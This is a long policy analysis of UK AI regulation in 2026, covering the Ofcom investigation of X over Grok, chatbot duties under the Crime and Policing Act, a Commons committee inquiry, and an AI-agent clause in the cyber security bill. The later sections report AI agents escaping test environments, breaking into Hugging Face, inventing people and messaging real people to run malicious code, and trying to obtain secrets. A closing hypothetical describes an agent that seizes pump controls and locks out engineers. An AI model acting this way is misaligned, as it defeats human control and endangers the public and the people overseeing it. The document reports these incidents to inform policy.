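X, Meta and TikTok challenged this power in the High Court over notices Ofcom sent them in February. Ofcom had asked for figures on content moderation, and the notices had nothing to do with Grok. X said complying would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. On October 30 the court ruled against all three companies. It held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and that a judge will interfere only if the decision was irrational or the demand disproportionate. The companies had given large figures for their costs without separating the extra cost of the notices from what the Act already required them to spend.

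If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional notice setting out its case, and the company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom can then order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is higher than the EU AI Act allows.

Ofcom's actual fines have been far smaller. When it opened the X case, it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, one of them against an AI "nudification" site that lacked proper age checks. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring an information request (Ofcom, 2026). The provider introduced the checks. Ofcom also fined the online forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information requests.

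For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it. The court must find the order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression. Kendall's reminder to X was accurate, but blocking the site would have required several more steps.

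### Where the investigation stands

Ofcom sent X its first binding information requests within a week or so of opening the case. In February and March, its researchers also tested X and Grok using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Ofcom therefore did not have to rely on X's word that the January fix worked. The Canadian institute, by contrast, was still negotiating over what OpenAI would show it.

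Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional notice. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It set aside the duties on children's access to harmful but legal material without making a finding, and said it might return to them. It planned another update before the end of the year.

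Part of the delay comes from giving X a full chance to answer before Ofcom decides anything. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes its decisions more likely to survive a challenge, and the October judgment supports that argument. But an AI company can release several new models in nine months. The European Commission opened its own investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on January 26, and it had not finished by early December either.

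### The gap for chatbots

Ofcom could investigate X over the images, but not xAI. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said on February 3 that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

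Even a chatbot within the Act's scope is only partly regulated. If a user asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo and it posts the result, the illegal content duties apply because other users can see the picture. They do not apply if the user makes the picture in the standalone Grok app and doesn't share it. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the separate rule on age checks for pornography.

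To close this gap, the government amended the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament and became law on April 29. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. The regulations can give these services duties like those X already has, apply those duties to companies abroad, and let Ofcom use its existing powers to demand information from the services and fine them.

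Ministers took a power to make these rules instead of writing them into the bill. The Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) argued in their *Delegated powers memorandum* that chatbots work differently from social networks and need tailored duties, and that the evidence needed to design those duties was not yet available. The power meant the government could act after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. Parliament scrutinises secondary legislation less closely than a bill, although both Houses must approve these regulations in draft. The weaker scrutiny matters more than usual here because ministers can use the regulations to amend an Act, under what lawyers call a Henry VIII power.

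On March 18 the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure than the government wanted, one that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

Section 248 binds no company until ministers use it. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), said that it "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots. Parliament requires ministers to lay either draft regulations or a progress report by December 31, 2026, so they could meet the deadline without closing the gap.

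Other parts of the Act create offences of making or supplying tools designed to produce intimate images of people or child sexual abuse images. The offences apply to companies as well as individuals. Platforms must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act also makes it a crime not to comply with an Ofcom decision on such images.

The new power would not clearly have helped in the Canadian case, because it concerns illegal content and a list of priority offences, not dangerous users in general. Section 248 mentions only one duty to report to the authorities, which concerns child sexual exploitation and abuse. In a similar case, a British minister might still find that the company had no duty to alert the authorities.

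### What moved the companies

X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but in the same period the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and California opened an inquiry. The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, attributes the change to "mounting pressure" from these inquiries together. In its announcement, X promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. This suggests that legal exposure played a part, but it doesn't show which country's law mattered most or whether X would have acted on the bad publicity alone.

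A less prominent part of the investigation provides better evidence of Ofcom's influence. Ofcom found that some accounts that had not passed X's age checks could still see pornography. This flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that had caused the outcry. X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, which led Ofcom to set that part of the case aside. X most likely acted because of Ofcom's powers, though the fix was probably easy.

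OpenAI faced no comparable regulator in Canada, so the most likely causes of its promises are publicity and the ministers' threat to legislate. The two came within days of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The promise of a direct contact with the RCMP looks like a response to the Canadian government, since press coverage alone probably wouldn't have led to it. The revised referral rule could have had other causes. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits in the United States that accused it of contributing to young people's suicides, which it denies, and it had an interest in avoiding another case like Tumbler Ridge.

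A threat to legislate does not always get ministers what they want, either. In 2026 the British government gave technology companies three months to stop children's devices from taking or showing nude images. By September it had judged their progress insufficient and announced that it was preparing a law, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) describes. OpenAI may have found Canada's demands easier to meet because they did not require it to redesign or withdraw a product. The lawsuits in California could reveal more about its reasons, since the claimants can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the ban and the new rule.

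## The House of Commons inquiry of 2026 and the call for an AI safety law

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers regulate what chatbots produce, but Britain still has no law on what a company must do before it releases a frontier model. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a select committee of 11 MPs led by Labour's Liam Byrne, began questioning companies and officials about this gap, and in November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Before it came to power in 2024, Labour had promised a law on the most powerful models.

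### The bill Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, Keir Starmer's new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out legislative plans, but listed no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Such a law might have given Britain legal grounds to object when Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

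Ministers then kept putting off the consultation. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to their wish to stay close to the Trump administration. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry on human rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament transcript). The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems like ChatGPT. On January 8, 2026, a peer complained in the House of Lords that the government had stalled and that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy rules without knowing what they would be (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The session ended without a bill, and by September Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister.

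Individual members of both Houses tried to legislate on AI themselves. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators. The bill would also have written the government's AI principles into law and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but it did not become law then either. In a Lords debate on June 4, 2026, a peer was still calling for statutory principles and AI officers, according to Parallel Parliament.

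Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill goes much further. It would prohibit superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control such systems. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which gave him a second way to pursue the issue.

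### The human rights inquiry

That committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on September 14, calling for a single AI regulator and a broad AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. The committee argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that existing law applies mainly once a system is in use, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers.

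Several regulators had told the committee in February that they wanted a body to coordinate their work, not a single AI regulator, because a general-purpose technology raises different problems in each sector. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. Those who spoke to the committee thought the law on discrimination was largely adequate but said they lacked the money to enforce it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*).

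The regulators have a good case where the harm is familiar, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates against women, because an employment or equality regulator knows the field and has law to apply. Their argument is weaker for a frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, because none of them is responsible for the decision to release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on that decision.

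### What a select committee can compel

On September 22 the committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on October 13. Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI, and one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The committee's announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), suggested that MPs might ask whether the law should require testing before release and whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and signs that human control was failing. Each company had a week to say whether it would attend. The letters contained ten questions, one about the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al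 Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

All four companies sent a representative. If one had refused, the committee could have issued a summons. Standing Order No. 152, the Commons rule that establishes departmental select committees, lets them send for persons, papers and records. A committee cannot punish anyone who ignores a summons, but it can report the refusal to the House, which may declare the person in contempt of Parliament. The Commons last fined someone for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. Reviving either penalty would invite a challenge under human rights law, because MPs would be both accusers and judges.

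Dominic Cummings's case showed that a finding of contempt now has little consequence. In 2018 a Commons committee investigating disinformation summoned Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, but he refused to attend. The House then ordered him to agree to a date, and he ignored the order. In April 2019 the Commons admonished him by passing a resolution, which did not require him to be present. Less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges recommended making it a crime to refuse a summons without a reasonable excuse, which would need an Act.

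A summons has no force abroad, but it does apply to a foreigner who visits the UK. In November 2018 the committee that Cummings had defied learned that Ted Kramer, an American software executive in a lawsuit against Facebook, was in London with internal Facebook documents. The Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the Commons' orders, sent a summons to Kramer's hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents. A committee could do the same to an AI executive visiting London, but it would need to know what documents to ask for.

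Commons committees also have no power to summon members of the House of Lords, such as Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness in October. He could have stayed away without even risking contempt.

American legislators can make stronger threats. The New York City Council heard from the same four companies under oath on October 5. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. The four companies appeared before the British committee by invitation, though it had not invited Musk's company. Anthropic sent New York the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, whereas all four witnesses in London worked on policy.

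### What the witnesses told MPs

The witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), names the first four speakers as Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all of whom had left the industry. According to SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, former employees questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public.

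MPs then put this evidence to the companies, which disagreed about whether they wanted a law. Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted an international convention and some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. He thought relying on voluntary commitments alone was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. Asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had sector regulators. Infobae reports all four positions.

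Sherman had taken a similar position in February, when he told the human rights committee that Britain's approach was sensible (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). Google's caution is more surprising because, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Demis Hassabis had publicly endorsed a slowdown in frontier development in September, a few weeks before Larter would not endorse a legal framework.

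The support from OpenAI and Anthropic is useful to the committee, but companies can have commercial reasons to want regulation. TechRadar observes that a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than a smaller rival. OpenAI's own proposals partly address this objection because they would apply to the largest developers and exempt small firms. A company may also sincerely want a rule that binds both it and its competitors, because it then loses less by being careful.

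Duff Gordon told the committee that OpenAI had recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. He called this evidence that the company was "not racing to the bottom" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). The decision does support his claim, because holding back a finished model is the most demanding step in the Seoul commitments. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the assessment and made the decision itself, and nobody in Britain could have required the same of a company that judged the risk differently. The committee later found that developers use different safety thresholds and each decide whether their own systems meet them.

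MPs also asked what would happen if AISI or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once, and could stop training or deployment if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that their companies do not always control a model once another company runs it on its own infrastructure, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These are new voluntary commitments, made in public to a parliamentary committee, and they leave each company to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

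The officials spoke last. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed that the institute cannot stop the release of a model, even one it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI, agreed that the whole arrangement was voluntary for now. The next day, Byrne said officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

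Byrne told Wired that he had wanted the hearing to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He had evidently reached a view before the witnesses spoke. But the most damaging testimony came from government officials, who had no reason to exaggerate the weakness of their position.

### The committee's ten gaps

The committee made the session the start of a long-term inquiry and published its first report five weeks later, on November 18. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. The committee uses OECD estimates to suggest that AI adoption could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The table lists each gap with the committee's proposed remedy, based on SCL's account of the recommendations.

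| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI |
| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Developers substantiate their claims, and a regulator can require outside verification |
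| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and the regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| 5. No required safety evidence before release | Developers provide an independently scrutinised assessment, and repeat it after material changes |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| 7. No power to stop a system | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
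| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such models, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | The law clarifies who is responsible along the supply chain and gives injured people a remedy |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

The fourth and least familiar gap is that safety promises mostly concern a model's release, but a model can do damage earlier. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments, and some of those models had reached live systems. A law that applied only at release would not have covered these failures.

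The eighth concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can download and run them. A company can switch off a model it hosts itself, but neither the developer nor a regulator can recall files that thousands of people have copied. A power to suspend a service is therefore useless for open-weight models, and any effective safeguard has to come before publication. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models, and a British regulator would have little power over those developers.

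The sixth and tenth gaps are both about how the state learns of a breach. Companies might report only what they expect to become public anyway, so a reporting duty works better if employees can safely contradict the company's account.

### Five approaches and a separate regulator

The committee lists five approaches that may all be necessary, as it does not think one law can do all this. Targeted legislation would deal with known risks. A general statutory duty to prevent harm would cover risks that nobody has yet listed, much as British employers must protect workers from dangers that no regulation names. A digital rights framework would give individuals protections and remedies, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Criminalising harmful misuse would deter people who use a model as a weapon, but would do nothing about harm a model causes without anyone intending it. An international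 convention could reach developers that British law cannot.

A general duty is attractive because it does not go out of date when models change. But it is vague, so a developer would not know in advance how much testing was enough, and a regulator would have to prove that the company had done too little. The committee proposes combining the duty with thresholds set by ministers. The first gap is therefore the most important one to close, because a regulator cannot enforce a threshold until it has been defined.

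The proposed regulator would be a new body, separate from AISI. Ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply the science and the regulator would enforce them. The committee does not want AISI to lose the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff its work depends on. One reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator is that companies may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them. But the new body would need people who understand frontier models, and would probably have to compete with AISI and the companies to hire them. The human rights committee's single regulator would have a wider task, covering AI throughout the economy.

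On paper, these proposals would settle most of what the Seoul commitments left open. Developers would have duties, outsiders would check compliance, and a public body could find a breach and keep the model off the British market. Enforcing the rules abroad would be difficult. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could probably forbid Larkfield to sell a model in London, but it could pause training in California only if Larkfield chose to obey or the American government helped.

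### What the government has promised

In 2026 the government greatly changed how it described the risk, but little else in its public position changed. In February it told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" (Westminster Brief). In April an MP asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That wording leaves room for an exception for frontier models, but he did not offer one.

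Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. Byrne wrote to Narayan on September 16 about the government's approach to regulation, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open whether it would introduce a bill.

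The largest change came on November 30, twelve days after the committee's report, when Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. An attack, apparently carried out with AI tools, had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Byrne asked how Britain would protect itself from AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham read out part of a new letter from AISI (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

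He then proposed four principles for an international agreement. Humans should keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. The leaders meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28 that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

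The middle two principles closely match the committee's calls for incident reporting and independent verification. But the committee wants a British Act to impose duties on developers, and said that the search for an international agreement must not delay them. Burnham has put the international agreement first. For now, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

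Downing Street's list contains firm promises. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Budget provides another £500 million for uses including testing frontier AI and defending against cyberattacks. The government will also pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services and their suppliers. The list does not mention an AI safety bill, a new regulator, a legal right for AISI to see models, or a power to stop a release. The omission may be deliberate, because the Business Secretary has argued that domestic law could cause Britain to lose access to new models.

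The government had published no formal response to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. By convention it has two months to reply to a select committee, which gives it until about January 18, 2027. The committee also asked for detailed G20 objectives within three months, including negotiating priorities, named ministers and milestones. Burnham's four principles supply some of the priorities. The committee wants its bill in the next parliamentary session, so even if ministers accept that recommendation, no company would have a new legal duty until 2027 at the earliest.

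## Britain's cyber security bill and the clause on AI agents

Downing Street promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which mainly concerns protecting services such as hospitals, power grids and water supplies from cyber attacks and breakdowns. Ministers spent much of 2026 rejecting AI amendments proposed by others, but in October they added their own clause on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement.

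A government can regulate AI through a law like this because the law binds whoever uses the technology in a service the public depends on. A water company, for example, has its pipes and offices in Britain, so ministers can make it secure its systems, report failures and avoid certain suppliers. Those suppliers then have to adapt if they want its business. But an amendment has to be relevant to its bill, so ministers could hardly have used this bill to make developers test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

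### Who has duties under the bill

Since 2018 the Network and Information Systems Regulations have required operators of essential services in health care, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure to secure the systems they rely on. The regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) extends them to data centres, companies that control large electricity loads, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT.

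According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, and load controllers, which remotely adjust consumers' appliances, of at least 300 megawatts. A minister told the Lords in July that the bill leaves out small managed service providers but covers larger ones because they have deep access to their customers' systems, according to Westminster Brief.

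The bill calls these organisations "regulated persons", and twelve regulators oversee them, mostly sector by sector. A company that only develops AI models is not a regulated person. If it ran a large enough data centre in Britain, it would become one, but its duties would cover the security of that data centre, not the safety of its models in general.

Regulated persons must manage the risks to their systems whatever the cause. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists equipment failure and human error alongside hacking. An AI agent that shut down a pumping station by mistake would therefore come under the bill even without a clause on AI.

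*Building a resilient nation*, by the consultant Felix, explains that after a significant incident a regulated person must send a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The reports go to its regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

### How a supplier becomes critical

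Attackers often get into an essential service through one of its suppliers. The bill therefore lets a regulator designate a supplier as "critical" and regulate it directly. According to Mondaq, the regulator must show that an incident could stop the supplier from delivering its goods or services, and that this would probably significantly affect the economy or daily life in some part of Britain. Later regulations will set out what a critical supplier must do and report.

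Most suppliers will never meet that test, but the bill can affect them through their customers. The UK government plans further regulations on how essential services manage supplier risks, for example through security checks or contractual requirements. A water company might then have to ask an AI developer for information that no regulator could demand from the developer.

Suppliers to banks and other financial firms come under a separate law, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. It lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators then make rules for that supplier, and can restrict its business with financial firms if it breaks them. Parliament passed this law mainly with large cloud companies in mind, most of which are American.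 An AI developer could qualify if enough banks came to depend on its models.

### The amendments ministers refused

In February 2026 a committee of MPs considered amendments on reporting AI incidents. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, asked their sponsor to withdraw them. He said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority over the rest (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* has the debate). His argument was reasonable for essential services, because a water company has to report a serious failure whether a hacker, a flood or an AI agent caused it. But it did not cover developers, who had no duty to report anything.

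Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill to prohibit superintelligence, proposed an amendment that would have let the Secretary of State shut systems down as a last resort in an emergency (Sobel, 2026, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). The amendment defined an emergency as a compromise of an important network, caused or worsened by an AI system that a data centre was using or deploying. The AI did not have to be acting autonomously. The power would work best on data centres in Britain, but most frontier models run mainly abroad. The cyber security bill left the Commons on June 16 without the amendment.

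Peers tried again in Grand Committee on September 1 and 3. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services, according to the UK Parliament's amendment paper. They wanted to learn whether the existing definition already covered large language models and AI agents. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the divided regulatory system, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers accepted none of these proposals. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment fails there if the government objects.

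### The agents that broke out

By then several AI agents had attacked real systems during tests. The best-known case began around July 9, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models escaped from the isolated test environment through a flaw in another company's software and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while still trying to complete the test. OpenAI staff did not find evidence of the break-in until the weekend of July 18. They told Hugging Face on July 20, after it had reported the break-in to the FBI, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation From AI Safety To AI*.

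Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had also entered outside systems. On August 4 AISI reported that an agent in its own testing had invented people to make a piece of code appear to have independent support, and had messaged real people to get them or their AI assistants to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns against treating the three cases as one. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the agent did not escape from anything. None of the three incidents happened in ordinary commercial use.

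The Hugging Face break-in, which many people see as the reason for the clause (Miller, *Cyber security*), cannot be the whole explanation, because ministers knew about it when they turned down the peers' amendments six weeks later. More developers confirmed similar incidents during September, and then an OpenAI agent got past the Australian government's defences. No personal medical records are known to have been accessed, but Narayan said in his speech on October 12 that the incident concerned him and that a breach of Britain's defences was likely, "if not inevitable" (Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

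On the same day, he told MPs that the government would set up a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and would consider strengthening the bill. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. Nuala Polo complained that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, which remained true for one week. Ministers tabled the clause on October 19, and the Lords agreed to it on October 26.

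### What the clause allows

The clause applies when someone's "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes a cyber incident. It lets ministers make regulations for investigating such incidents, covering inspections, tests, evidence gathering, and penalties for people who do not cooperate. The government says it wants to learn how these incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers have promised to consult industry first, and both Houses must approve the regulations.

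The regulations will also have to define the main terms, including what counts as an AI agent and when someone has lost control of one. Loss of control is hard to define because, as Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, points out, "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that let an agent run for months without checking on it could argue that it had lost nothing. Ministers could close this gap by defining loss of oversight to include a failure to set any up.

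Near misses are a second weakness of the bill. As it stands, Miller says, reporting them is voluntary. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which accompanied Narayan's statement in October, said the government would look at how to identify and report them. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and although its defences stopped the attempt, no law would have required a report. Miller's company has a commercial interest in closer monitoring of agents, but the example is fair, because a failed attempt can reveal the same fault as a successful one.

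### Whether it reaches developers abroad

Published accounts disagree about whether the bill would cover AI companies. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She writes that a model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. Before the clause appeared, Polo expressed concern to ITPro that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

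The bill could probably cover a developer based abroad, but less easily than Smith suggests. The test for a critical supplier depends on the harm an incident would do in Britain, so being based elsewhere does not obviously exempt a developer. But selling a model to an energy company does not by itself make the developer a critical supplier. A regulator has to designate it and show that a problem with its service would probably cause significant disruption. A regulator could plausibly show this for a company whose agent helps to balance the electricity grid, but not for one whose chatbot drafts the grid operator's emails.

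The way the energy company gets the model also matters. If it buys access through a cloud provider, the cloud provider is its supplier, and the bill already regulates cloud providers. If it downloads an open-weight model, the developer may not know, and probably does not count as a supplier under the bill. Smith thinks the bill could cover open-weight developers too. A British regulator would find that hard to establish, and would find it harder to enforce the bill against a developer in China.

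The investigation powers could reach further than the reporting duty, depending on whom the regulations allow officials to inspect or question. Ministers do not seem to regard the clause as a general power to test frontier models. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave his warning about losing access to new models when the BBC asked him on December 6 whether the law could force developers to allow independent testing. His answer suggests he did not think Parliament was about to give him that power.

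If an AI agent caused a cyber incident, the clause would help the government find out why the agent failed. It does not require anyone to show that a model is safe before release, a requirement the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants in a wider law.

### Risky vendors and contracts

In August ministers had proposed other powers that could affect AI companies without mentioning them. Under the bill's high-risk vendor regime, the government could give essential services binding directions about suppliers that pose a serious risk to national security. According to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, the government could require extra security measures, a phased withdrawal of the supplier's products or, in the most serious cases, a ban on buying them.

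These directions bind the customer, so they work even if the vendor ignores British law. Britain used the same method against the Chinese company Huawei when it ordered telephone networks to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. The regime could be more useful than critical supplier status for open-weight models from China, because the government could tell a power company to stop using one without having to find or fine its developer. But it is a poor tool for most AI safety problems, such as an American model with weak safeguards, because the government designed it for vendors with links to hostile states.

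The second scheme concerns contracts that an essential service has not yet signed. Providers unsure about a vendor will be able to ask the government for a risk assessment and advice. Mondaq reports that Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who proposed an AI Authority, warned that ministers could go further and force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. He was describing what the powers would permit, not an announced plan. If ministers did this, the Cabinet Office could stop an unsafe system before installation, which the AI clause cannot do. But it would also have to assess many ordinary software purchases, and a water company might wait weeks for permission to replace a failing control system.

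Both schemes rely on the state's power to control what others may buy. They are separate from the safety terms a public body can write into its own contracts.

### An agent out of control at a water company

Suppose an English water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps and save electricity, and the agent is built on a model from Larkfield, the invented Californian developer. One night the agent gives itself access to controls it was never meant to use, shuts down several pumping stations and blocks the engineers who try to restart them. A town of 80,000 people has no water until the next afternoon.

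The water company must send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a full report within 72 hours, even if it does not yet know that the agent was responsible. In England it reports to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which handles these rules for the environment secretary, and to the National Cyber Security Centre. If a large managed service provider had installed and run the agent, that provider might also have to report to its regulator, the Information Commission. Larkfield does not have to report unless a regulator has already designated it as a critical supplier.

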